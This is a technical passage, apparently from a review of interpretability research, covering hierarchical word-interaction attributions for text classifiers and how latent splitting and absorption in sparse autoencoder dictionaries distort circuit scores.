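| Score each word alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Measure the effect of removing the word from the phrase | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Give each word an equal share of the phrase's score | −1 | −1 | −2 |

We can't work out what a phrase's words do from the phrase's score alone. If one model scores "not" at 0, "good" at 2 and "not good" at −2, a different model that added −3 for "not" and 1 for "good" would also output −2 for the phrase. We also can't predict the phrase's score by adding the words' separate scores, which in the first model gives 2 instead of −2. *Hierarchical explanations* therefore score words, phrases and whole sentences separately, and show where combining them changes the result.

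### Dividing each activation in two

In *Beyond Word Importance* (2018), Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced a way to score a phrase without removing anything from the text. Their method, *contextual decomposition*, was designed for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. It divides every activation h into a part due to the phrase, β, and a remainder, γ:

$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

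At the input, words in the phrase belong to β and all other words to γ. When the network takes a weighted sum, the method applies the weights to β and γ separately. When the network multiplies two activations, the product of their β parts goes to β and every other term goes to γ. The phrase's score is the β part of the output.

In the example, the output for "not good" is the sum of two terms, 1 × 2 = 2 and −2 × 2 = −4. To score "good", the method counts the first term, which involves only "good" and a constant, and assigns the second to the remainder because it involves "not". "Good" therefore scores 2, while "not" scores 0. "Not good" includes both terms and scores −2. Subtracting the words' scores from the phrase's gives the *interaction*, −2 − 0 − 2 = −4. Murdoch and colleagues used the same subtraction to find negations in a trained LSTM. How to assign mixed terms is a choice, though,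 and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies it as a source of error.

Contextual decomposition was meant to correct scores that words inherit from the phrase around them. In "used to be my favorite", earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative, apparently because the whole phrase is negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

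Murdoch and colleagues also tested longer phrases whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, a gradient method 0.61 and removing the phrase 0.58. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input, reached 0.33 and gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

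### Building phrases from words

A text contains many possible phrases, so Singh and colleagues added a search. They also extended contextual decomposition to other networks, with a simpler rule for ReLU, which sets β to ReLU(β) and leaves the rest of the output to γ. Their *agglomerative* algorithm builds a hierarchy from the bottom up:

1. Score every word separately.
2. Add the highest-ranked groups to the hierarchy. At first, each group is a single word.
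3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word to form new candidates.
4. Rank each candidate by its score minus the score of the group it extends.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the hierarchy covers the whole text.

In one review, an LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. It made an error only when the two phrases were joined, scoring the result as positive, which suggests that the error lies in how the LSTM combined them. Scores for single words would not have revealed this.

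Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 4 an interaction score, but it doesn't subtract the score of the added word. If "film" scores 0 and both "great" and "great film" score 2, extending "film" to "great film" gets a rank of 2 even though the two words don't interact. A merge is therefore not evidence that the model computes anything from the combination. To test for an interaction, one has to subtract both words' scores from the phrase's score, as Murdoch and colleagues did.

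Only limited evidence shows that the hierarchy helps people. Singh and colleagues asked 11 graduate students to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. On film reviews, students did better than chance with contextual decomposition, both with and without the hierarchy, and the two versions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On photographs, students did better than chance only with the hierarchical version, but its lead over the other methods was not significant either.

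### Should the surrounding words count?

Jin, Wei and colleagues objected in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) that these scores still depend on the surrounding words. An interaction is a phrase's score minus the scores of its parts on their own. If the score of "good" already reflects the "not" beside it, the subtraction no longer isolates what the combination adds. They therefore require a phrase to have the same score in every sentence, which they call *context independence*.

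Contextual decomposition lacks this property. For a nonlinear function σ, and ignoring constants, its original rule averages the phrase's effect with and without the remainder:

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)]$$

Let σ be ReLU and β be 2. If the surrounding words contribute nothing, β′ is 2. If they contribute −2, the first bracket is 0 and β′ is 1, so the surrounding words have halved the phrase's score.

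Singh and colleagues' rule for ReLU avoids this problem, but their rule for constants brings it back. They divide the constant in a weighted sum between β and γ in proportion to the sizes of the two contributions. If the phrase contributes 2 and the constant is 1, the phrase's part is 3 when the other words contribute nothing and 2.5 when they contribute −2.

Jin and colleagues' remedy, *sampling and occlusion*, averages over many possible contexts:

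1. Remove the words next to the phrase, up to a chosen number N.
2. Use a language model trained on similar text to generate K different replacements for them.
3. For each replacement, run the classifier once with the phrase and once with blank padding in its place.
4. Subtract the second output from the first, and average the differences.

Let s be the classifier's output, p the phrase, cₖ the k-th set of replacement words, r the rest of the sentence and ∅ the padding. The score is

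$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(p, c_k, r) - s(\varnothing, c_k, r)\big]$$

If one in ten sampled contexts contains "not", then "good" has an effect of +2 in nine contexts and −2 in one, for an average of 1.6. It gets this score even when the actual text is "not good". The score is only approximately independent of context, because words further away stay in place. Jin and colleagues used N = 10 and K = 20.

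They tested the method on two sentiment classifiers, an LSTM and the early transformer BERT. They compared word scores with the fixed weights that a linear model gives each word, and phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases. The table shows the correlations on film reviews. GradSHAP is a gradient-based method that scores individual words, and "sampled decomposition" is contextual decomposition averaged over sampled contexts.

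| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion in the original sentence | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Phrase given to the model alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Singh and colleagues' version | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Sampled decomposition | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
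| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Sampling helped a great deal on BERT. On the LSTM, simply giving the model the phrase alone did almost as well.

The word test may favor methods whose scores vary little with context, because a linear model's weights don't depend on context. Jin and colleagues also report results with each word's score averaged over all the sentences where it occurs, which removes most of the variation from context. On BERT, averaging raised contextual decomposition's word correlation from 0.23 to 0.36, but sampling and occlusion still had 0.63. So sensitivity to context accounts for only part of the gap between the two methods.

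A more serious limitation is that both tests compare scores with the usual meanings of words, not with what the classifier does. If a classifier treats a phrase in a way that doesn't match its usual meaning, accurate scores should differ from people's ratings.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the classifier itself. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM with reversed labels on isolated words but normal labels on sentences, and it was as accurate on sentences as before. When they gave this LSTM each word alone, its scores had a correlation of −0.38 with the linear weights, while the correlations for both sampling methods stayed above 0.60. So a model's response to an isolated word can be a poor guide to how it uses that word in a sentence.

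### When the actual context is the question

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes their scores a form of *global* explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. An average of 1.6 for "good" does little to explain why the model rated this particular text as negative. Here "good" appears next to "not", and its measured effect is to lower the output by 2.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, argue that interactions between words depend closely on context, so the calculation should include the actual neighbours. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction is weakest. For two adjacent spans A and B, with some set S of neighbouring spans present, the interaction is

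$$f(S, A, B) - f(S, A) - f(S, B) + f(S)$$

HEDGE averages this over different choices of S. In the review "a waste of good performance", it found that "waste of good" was the most important span for the negative prediction, even though "good" alone is positive.

However, context affects only where HEDGE splits the text. To score a span, it runs the model on that span alone. Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from the full reviews and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted label. On an LSTM, the average fall was 0.458 with HEDGE's scores, 0.441 with scores from removing one word at a time, and 0.384 with contextual decomposition. Scores for isolated words therefore predicted effects in real sentences well, which suggests that strong reversals like "not good" are uncommon among the top-scoring words of these reviews.

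Starting from the whole text can reveal interactions that the agglomerative search misses. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes an LSTM that misjudged a review because it failed to combine "never" and "fails". HEDGE exposed the mistake, but Singh and colleagues' method did not. Both methods group only adjacent words. *PE* (2024) criticises HEDGE for this, since words far apart can also interact.

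### Searching for groups through their members

To find interactions between any words, one would have to check a huge number of groups. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make this manageable by assuming that only a few interactions matter. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX finds the double negative. It does this by hiding different sets of words and writing the output as a sum over groups T:

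$$f(S) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

S is the set of words left visible. Each group of words T has a coefficient F(T), which is added if an even number of the group's words are visible and subtracted if the number is odd. A large coefficient means the group as a whole matters.

The "not good" example has two nonzero coefficients, 1 for "not" and −1 for the pair. The coefficient for "good" is zero because the word raises the output by 2 when "not" is hidden and lowers it by 2 when "not" is visible. So a word can belong to an important pair and still have an average effect of zero.

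SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five words in a text of 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold by assuming that important groups usually have important subsets. ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Hide random sets of words and record the model's output for each.
2. Train *gradient-boosted trees* to predict these outputs. These are a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
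3. Calculate the trees' coefficients F(T) exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of their tasks.
4. If it improves predictions, refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs.

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than a linear model that scored words or other inputs separately. Faithfulness measures how well an explanation predicts the network's output when different inputs are hidden. Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to remove from Llama-3.1-8B, and the pruned models answered history questions more accurately than those pruned with the linear model.

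### What the 80% figure measures

To test the assumption about subsets, Butler and colleagues defined the *direct subset rate*. Let L be the list of the k groups with the largest coefficients. For each group T on the list, they remove one member at a time and count how often the remaining group is also on the list. With d(T) for this count and |T| for the number of members, the rate is the average share:

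$$\text{DSR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{T \in L} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

The empty group has no members to remove, so its share is set to 1. In their example, the top four groups are the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three each have a share of 1, and the last has a share of ½ because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

The rate stayed above 80% on 20 samples from two tasks, classifying sentiment with DistilBERT and matching images to captions with CLIP. Butler and colleagues used SPEX to find the coefficients, and SPEX doesn't assume that important groups have important subsets, so the result is not circular. It is good evidence that the assumption usually holds in these tasks. But both models are small encoders that don't generate text. The 80% figure doesn't cover question answering with Llama models, a task to which Butler and colleagues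 also applied ProxySPEX.

It is also easy to read too much into the figure, because single words and the empty group raise the average without providing any evidence about interactions. In the example, the rate is 7/8 even though the only group with more than one member is missing half of its direct subsets. A stricter measure counts a group only if all its subsets are on the list. This rate was lower and fell somewhat as the list grew, though Butler and colleagues still considered it strong support.

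The high rates are also partly a result of the mathematics. If a model adds 1 to its output only when two words are both present (an AND gate), the empty group, each word and the pair all have coefficients of size ¼. The single-word coefficients are large only because they average over texts in which the other word is hidden half the time. So even a rate of 100% would not mean that each word contributes on its own.

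### Where the search succeeds and fails

Decision trees are good at finding groups whose members matter separately. A tree repeatedly splits its data on whichever input best separates high outputs from low ones. In the *staircase function* x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each x is 1 if a word is visible and 0 if it is hidden. XOR is 1 if exactly one of two words is visible. The table compares the two functions by the average effect of making a word visible when each of the other words is visible half the time.

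| Word and stage | Staircase | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, before any split | 1.75 | 0 |
| x₂, before any split | 0.75 | 0 |
| x₃, before any split | 0.25 | not present |
| x₂, once x₁ is visible | 1.5 | −1 |
| x₃, once x₁ and x₂ are visible | 1 | not present |

On the staircase, the tree splits on x₁, then x₂, then x₃, and recovers the whole function. With XOR, each word raises the output in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half, so neither offers a useful first split. The effect of x₂ would become obvious after a split on x₁, but the tree would make that split only by chance in a finite sample. In a long text, it could just as easily split on an irrelevant word and miss the pair, even though the pair accounts for all the variation in the output.

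"Not good" falls between these cases. "Good" has an average effect of zero, but "not" has an average effect of −2, so a tree can split on "not" first and then find the effect of "good". The search can reach a group only through a series of useful splits, but not every word in the group needs an average effect of its own.

Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness in a simulation with ten random groups of five inputs, none of which had important subsets. Boosted trees did poorly in that simulation, although they had done far better than other models on a function with a full hierarchy. The high subset rates on the two tasks suggest that real language models do not often compute something like XOR on those tasks.

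Testing pairs directly avoids the problem. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) use the same four-way difference as HEDGE, but apply it to every pair of inputs. For XOR, this gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so the method detects the interaction, but the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of words.

Tsang and colleagues also state that if a large group interacts, all of its subsets do too. This is compatible with XOR-like cases because their definition only requires a subset to interact in some context. In a three-word version of XOR, two of the words have an interaction of −2 when the third is hidden and +2 when it is visible. These average to zero, so a search based on averages would miss the interaction. Tsang and colleagues square the interactions before averaging, so the two values can't cancel.

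Another option is to correct the trees' estimates afterward. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX reports the trees' interactions, which may differ from the model's. Their method, ProxySHAP, can also estimate interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. If the trees missed an XOR pair, its effect would remain in the errors, so this correction could recover it.

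ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction doesn't always help. Thies and colleagues recommend it for groups of up to k inputs out of n mainly when n is below 30 or the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). With 100 words, that means far more than 100 runs for pairs and far more than 10,000 for groups of three. For larger groups in long texts, the correction can add more noise than it removes, and the search again depends on what the trees found.

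## What happens to a score when one latent splits into several?

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, and a larger dictionary for the same model often *splits* a general latent into several specific ones. The model has not changed, so there is still the same amount to explain. But each new latent accounts for only part of the old latent's effect, so some scoring methods miss the effect entirely or count it several times.

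### Why larger dictionaries split latents

Splitting can improve both things that training rewards, accurate reconstruction and few active latents. Suppose a model is about to write "during" in six kinds of context. In context i its activation is v + 0.5uᵢ, where v is common to all six and uᵢ reflects the particular context. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Three possible dictionaries are:

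| Latents in the dictionary | Number of latents | Active at once | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| v and each uᵢ | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| v + 0.5uᵢ for each context | 6 | 1 | 0 |

If a dictionary has only one latent, the best choice for it is close to v. If the dictionary has six, training favours the last row, which reconstructs each activation with a single active latent. None of these six latents represents v alone, even though v is part of every activation. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to v and 0.8 to each of the others.

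*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case of splitting, a transcoder with a separate latent for every training example. It would reconstruct the data very well, but only by memorising it.

The team that introduced circuit tracing tested for splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all twelve, as a general "say during" latent would be. They found only latents that were active on some of the prompts, and latents seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. Twelve prompts for one word is a small test, and it doesn't show that the model lacks a general "during" feature. As in the example above, the model could have a general feature that the dictionary lacks. The narrower latents may also be meaningful, since different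 contexts can call for the word for different reasons.

### One effect, six small scores

Suppose a general latent contributes 0.60 to the output on each of 60 prompts. In a larger dictionary, six latents with the same direction replace it, and each is active on ten of the prompts. (Six identical directions would not improve the reconstruction, so real split latents differ somewhat, but the arithmetic is clearer without the differences.)

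On every prompt, one of the six latents is active and contributes 0.60, so each latent's average contribution over all 60 prompts is only 0.10. A threshold of 0.15 would have kept the general latent but removes all six replacements, so the resulting circuit omits an effect present on every prompt.

If each of the six narrow latents inherits the general latent's score of 0.60, they all pass the threshold, but their scores add up to 3.60, six times the actual effect.

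| How the latent gets its score | Each narrow latent | Sum of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 60 prompts | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average over the ten prompts where it is active | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Whole score of the general latent | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Share of that score, in proportion to use | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Score on one prompt | 0.60 if active, otherwise 0 | 0.60 |

How much of the score a narrow latent should inherit depends on which prompts are averaged. On a single prompt where it is active, it does everything the general latent used to do, so it should get the full 0.60. The same is true for an average over only the ten prompts where it is active. For an average over all 60 prompts, it should get a sixth of that, or 0.10.

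This problem is simpler than the redundancy of an OR gate, where removing either part alone has no effect. Removing one of these six latents lowers the output by 0.60 on ten prompts, and removing all six lowers it by 0.60 on all 60. The average effects add up exactly because no two latents are ever active together.

Lowering the threshold below 0.10 would bring back the six latents, but it would also include any latent that contributes 0.10 on every prompt, which has the same average but a very different role. Real splits can also be unequal. If the six latents are active on 30, 12, 6, 6, 3 and 3 prompts, their averages are 0.30, 0.12, 0.06, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03. The threshold of 0.15 then keeps only the first, so the circuit appears to show a mechanism that works in one context, although the model uses it in six.

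Averaging over active prompts avoids this, but a latent that contributes 0.60 on just one of 60 prompts then gets the same score as the general latent, even though its score rests on a single observation. It is more informative to report both a latent's average contribution when active and the fraction of prompts on which it is active. Multiplying the two gives the average over all prompts.

### Shares and similarities

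*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of these shares. It compares dictionaries using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another while minimizing the total distance moved, weighted by amount. The material here is each latent's *energy*, its mean squared activation when its decoder direction has length 1. Each dictionary's energies are scaled to add up to 1. More similar latents count as closer together, and the optimal plan shows how much of a latent in one dictionary corresponds to each latent in the other.

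In their model of a split, a general latent has activation z. The inputs fall into groups A₁, A₂ and so on that don't overlap, and narrow latent i has activation z on group Aᵢ and 0 elsewhere. All the latents have the same decoder direction. If mᵢ is the energy of narrow latent i and m is the total, then

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{m_i}{m}, \qquad \rho_i = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

The share is the fraction of the general latent's energy that goes to narrow latent i. The *co-activation* ρ measures how similar the two latents' activations are across all inputs, from 0 if they are never active together to 1 if their activations are always proportional. If the general latent splits into six equal narrow latents, each has a share of 1/6 but a co-activation of 0.41 with the general latent.

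A similarity score is therefore a poor guide to how much a latent should inherit. Multiplying the general latent's 0.60 by each co-activation would give six scores of about 0.245, for a total of 1.47. The squared co-activations add up to 1, so multiplying by them instead would keep the total at 0.60. A researcher who counted only co-activations above 0.5 as matches would also miss the split, concluding that the general latent had no counterpart in the larger dictionary, although the six narrow latents together reproduce it exactly. Matching by decoder direction would find all six, with a similarity of 1 each.

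The result may not carry over to trained dictionaries. When one general latent is matched with its replacements, only one plan is possible, so the energies alone determine the shares. In a full dictionary, as Suvorikova and colleagues note, all the latents compete for the same energy, and the plan can differ.

Shares of energy can also differ from shares of attribution, because energy depends on the square of the activation. Suppose a general latent splits into two that are each active on half the inputs, one with activation 1 and the other with activation 3. Their energy shares are 10% and 90%. If a unit of activation raises the output by the same amount for both latents, their attribution shares are 25% and 75%.

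Suvorikova and colleagues also relate co-activation to effects on the output. They define the *causal similarity* of two latents by removing each in turn and comparing the resulting changes in the output across all inputs. If the changes are small enough for a linear approximation, and the output's sensitivity to the activation is the same on every input, then

$$s = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd,\, Jd')$$

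where d and d′ are the latents' decoder directions and J is the matrix of derivatives that describes this sensitivity. Since a cosine is never larger than 1 in size, the linearised causal similarity can't exceed the co-activation. In the six-latent example, it is exactly 0.41. That is compatible with each narrow latent having exactly the general latent's effect on its own ten prompts, because on the other 50 the general latent changes the output and the narrow one does nothing.

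In a real network, the sensitivity usually varies between inputs, so the bound must use a version of co-activation that gives more weight to inputs where the latents have larger effects. If the output is three times as sensitive in one of the six contexts, the bound rises to 0.80 for that context's latent and falls to 0.27 for the other five. The small-change condition also matters, because attribution patching relies on the same kind of linear approximation and its errors on factual recall were large. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error of their approximation, but only under further assumptions about how smooth the network is.

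### Looking for diluted scores

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, suspect that splitting lowered some of their scores. They score latents from the model's weights alone, passing each latent's decoder direction through the query and key weights of the next attention layer to calculate how strongly it would attend to every other latent. They call a latent a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten latents. They found that 53.82% of latents were query specialists in Gemma-2-9B, but only 9.75% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionaries have 32,768 latents each, twice as many as the Gemma ones.

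Liu and Deng suggest that the larger dictionaries may represent one direction x as the sum of two latents, αx and (1 − α)x. The first latent's attention scores are then only α times what they would be for x:

$$s_{\text{split}} = \alpha \, s_{\text{whole}}$$

Smaller scores spread attention more evenly, so fewer latents pass the 95% threshold. This dilution differs from the six-latent example, where the latents are active on different prompts. Here both latents are active at once, so each one's score is too low on every prompt, and averaging over only the prompts where it is active would not correct it.

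This explanation is incomplete because the formula leaves out normalisation, whereas Liu and Deng's main method rescales each decoder direction before scoring it. Rescaling would cancel α, so two latents pointing in exactly the same direction would each score as high as the original. Training should also discourage such pairs, since one active latent could replace both. Dilution could still occur if the directions differed. For example, if x were the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each would keep about 71% of the score after rescaling, provided that its component perpendicular to x had no effect on attention.

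Liu and Deng presented splitting as a hypothesis but did not test it. They also point out that each latent in a larger dictionary competes with more latents for attention, which could lower the pass rate without any splitting. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap between them is weak evidence of dilution.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a more direct test that changes the dictionary's size but not the model. The researchers built a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, using the highest-scoring 10% of the latents that received a score. They measured *reuse*, the average fraction of an example's circuit made up of latents that appear in at least half of all the circuits. Splitting could reduce reuse sharply. A general latent that appears in every circuit counts as reused, but if six latents each replace it in a sixth of the circuits, none of the six counts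 as reused.

With about 16,000 latents per layer in Gemma-2-2B, reuse was 41% for adding two-digit numbers, 29% for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and 22% for the Mary-and-John task. The researchers tested larger dictionaries only on these three tasks because reuse was lower on the other three. With about 65,000 latents per layer, reuse fell slightly on addition and stayed the same on the colour and Mary-and-John tasks. Splitting therefore seems to explain little of the variation between examples on these tasks.

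This is consistent with the "during" test. Examples of a task such as Mary-and-John follow a fixed pattern, so a latent that has become specific to one kind of context can still be active on all of them. The researchers concluded that the latents shared across Mary-and-John examples represent the sentence pattern, while those that select the name vary between examples. The "during" prompts were designed to share only the next word, so they were better suited to revealing a split between contexts. Splitting should distort average scores most when the prompts are varied, and researchers need varied prompts to show that a mechanism is general.

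### Decomposing the weights instead

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid dictionaries of activations and divide up the model's weights. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, V, and writes another, U. A second network estimates each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, at every token. Training rewards low importance overall, which favors decompositions that explain each output with few pieces.

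VPD differs from a dictionary mainly in how it treats unimportant pieces. An inactive latent in a dictionary contributes nothing, whereas a VPD piece with an importance of 0 may be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same for any combination of these settings. Training tests random combinations as well as *adversarial* ones, which an optimiser chooses to disrupt the output as much as possible.

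This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose VPD replaced one piece with six full-strength copies and marked each as important in only one context. One permitted combination would turn on all six at once, making their contribution six times too large. If each copy had a sixth of the original strength, the total would be right, but all six would have to be important in every context. A single piece does the same job with a sixth of the importance penalty.

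Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using half, one, two and four times the number of pieces in their main decomposition. The number of pieces active at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 at every size. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed roughly constant, so a worse fit does not explain the flat count. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

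A larger transcoder could have more active latents because it has found more features. To check for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for latents in a small transcoder that matched more than one latent in a transcoder eight times as large. Two latents matched if the cosine similarity between their output directions was above 0.5. They found that 57.0% of the small transcoder's latents had more than one match. Between the smallest and largest VPD decompositions, which also differed in size by a factor of eight, only 2.7% of pieces did.

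The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because VPD's pieces vary between training runs. Between runs that differed only in random seed, the best match for a piece's output direction had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Many pieces probably had no match above 0.5, let alone two. The pattern held for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, but the flat count is stronger evidence that VPD doesn't use extra capacity for splitting.

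A stable number of pieces doesn't establish that they are the model's real mechanisms. The count depends on how activity is defined, and a different measure gave about 10,000 for the main decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, which would explain why the pieces change with the random seed. When they ran the model on only the pieces marked as important, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training.

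The protection against splitting is also incomplete, because it depends on unimportant pieces being harmless in any combination. The output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every attack, but they consider theirs less robust than they would like. They report the same resistance to splitting in toy models and in another small language model, but have not yet applied VPD to a large one.

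VPD can also make the opposite error. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the direction they read or against it. A score for such a piece would combine the importance of both. Even a perfect decomposition would not fix the averaging problem for mechanisms that really are specialised. If a piece contributes 0.60 on a sixth of the prompts and nothing on the rest, its average is still 0.10, and a threshold of 0.15 removes it.

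## When does a specific latent take credit for a general one?

When a latent splits, several narrow latents replace the general one. In *absorption*, the general latent stays in the dictionary and seems to work, but it is inactive on some inputs where its concept is present. On those inputs, a more specific latent supplies the general direction along with its own. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in every language-model dictionary they tested. Their main example is a latent that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". On that word, a latent for "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

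### Why training favours absorption

Let f₁ be the direction of the feature "starts with S" and f₂ the direction of the feature "short". Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and f₂ is present only when f₁ is. Chanin and colleagues consider a dictionary with two latents, in which a number δ from 0 to 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
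| General latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The *encoder direction* determines when a latent is active. Its dot product with the input is the latent's activation, with negative values set to zero. If only f₁ is present, the general latent has activation 1, the specific latent has activation 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. If both features are present, the activations are

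$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(1-\delta) = 1-\delta, \qquad z_2 = 1$$

and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ. If both features are present on a fraction p₁₁ of inputs and f₁ alone on a fraction p₁₀, the average total is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Training penalises this total, which pushes δ up. At δ = 1, the general latent is inactive whenever the specific feature is present.

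Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The proof also assumes that each feature always has the same strength, and it lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises. Letting the direction grow exaggerates how much absorption lowers the penalty. If decoder directions must have length 1, the specific latent's activation has to rise to √(1 + δ²). At δ = 1, the total then falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty.

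Chanin and colleagues also trained small dictionaries on artificial data with four perpendicular features. Each latent learned one feature when the features occurred independently. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the second feature's latent absorbed the first feature's direction.

Absorption was incomplete when the general feature varied in strength. With both features at strength 1, the general latent had an activation of 0.22 and the specific one 1.27, matching the length-1 version of the derivation with δ ≈ 0.78. The specific latent always adds the same amount of the general direction, and the general latent adds the rest. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the specific latent already supplied all of the general direction needed, so the general latent did not activate. Weaker absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the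 general one 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a strict hierarchy.

### What absorption does to scores

Suppose the general feature adds 1.0 to the output and the specific feature adds 0.2. On an input with both, the latents contribute:

| δ | General latent | Specific latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The total is correct in every row and the reconstruction is exact, so neither can reveal which row describes the dictionary.

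Under full absorption, the general latent is silent, so a specific latent that inherits its score from the general one gets zero, even though removing the specific latent lowers the output by 1.2. That 1.2 correctly measures the latent's effect, but it is six times the effect of the concept "short", which contributes only 0.2. The general latent's measured effect of 0 understates the importance of "starts with S", because the model depends on that feature for most of its output.

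Averaging over prompts makes it harder to notice when a specific latent takes credit for a general one. Suppose the general feature is present on 100 prompts and the specific one on 20 of them. If the general latent contributes 1.0 on the other 80 prompts and nothing on those 20, its average contribution is 0.80. This makes it look slightly weak but doesn't show that it misses a fifth of its cases. If the specific latent inherits the 0.80, its score matches neither its measured effect nor the effect of its concept.

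A general latent can also have many exceptions, each handled by a different specific latent. Chanin and colleagues warn that a circuit may then need many more latents than expected. Most of these specific latents would have low scores when averaged over prompts, as happens after a split.

We can separate the two effects by ablating only part of the specific latent. If we leave its f₁ component in place and remove the rest, the output falls by 0.2. This method requires knowing the general direction.

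### The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues ran this test on a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on average. To find the general direction, they trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts a word's first letter from the model's activations. Latent 6510 looked like the dictionary's "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines how many S words it is active on with how rarely it is active on other words, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was not active on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which is active on variants such as "SHORT", was active instead.

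Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is (presumably on other S words), so it adds about as much of the probe direction as latent 6510 normally would.

To measure the effect on the output, they used prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and subtracted the average score of the wrong letters from the score of the right one. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they projected the probe direction out of latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the effect almost disappeared.

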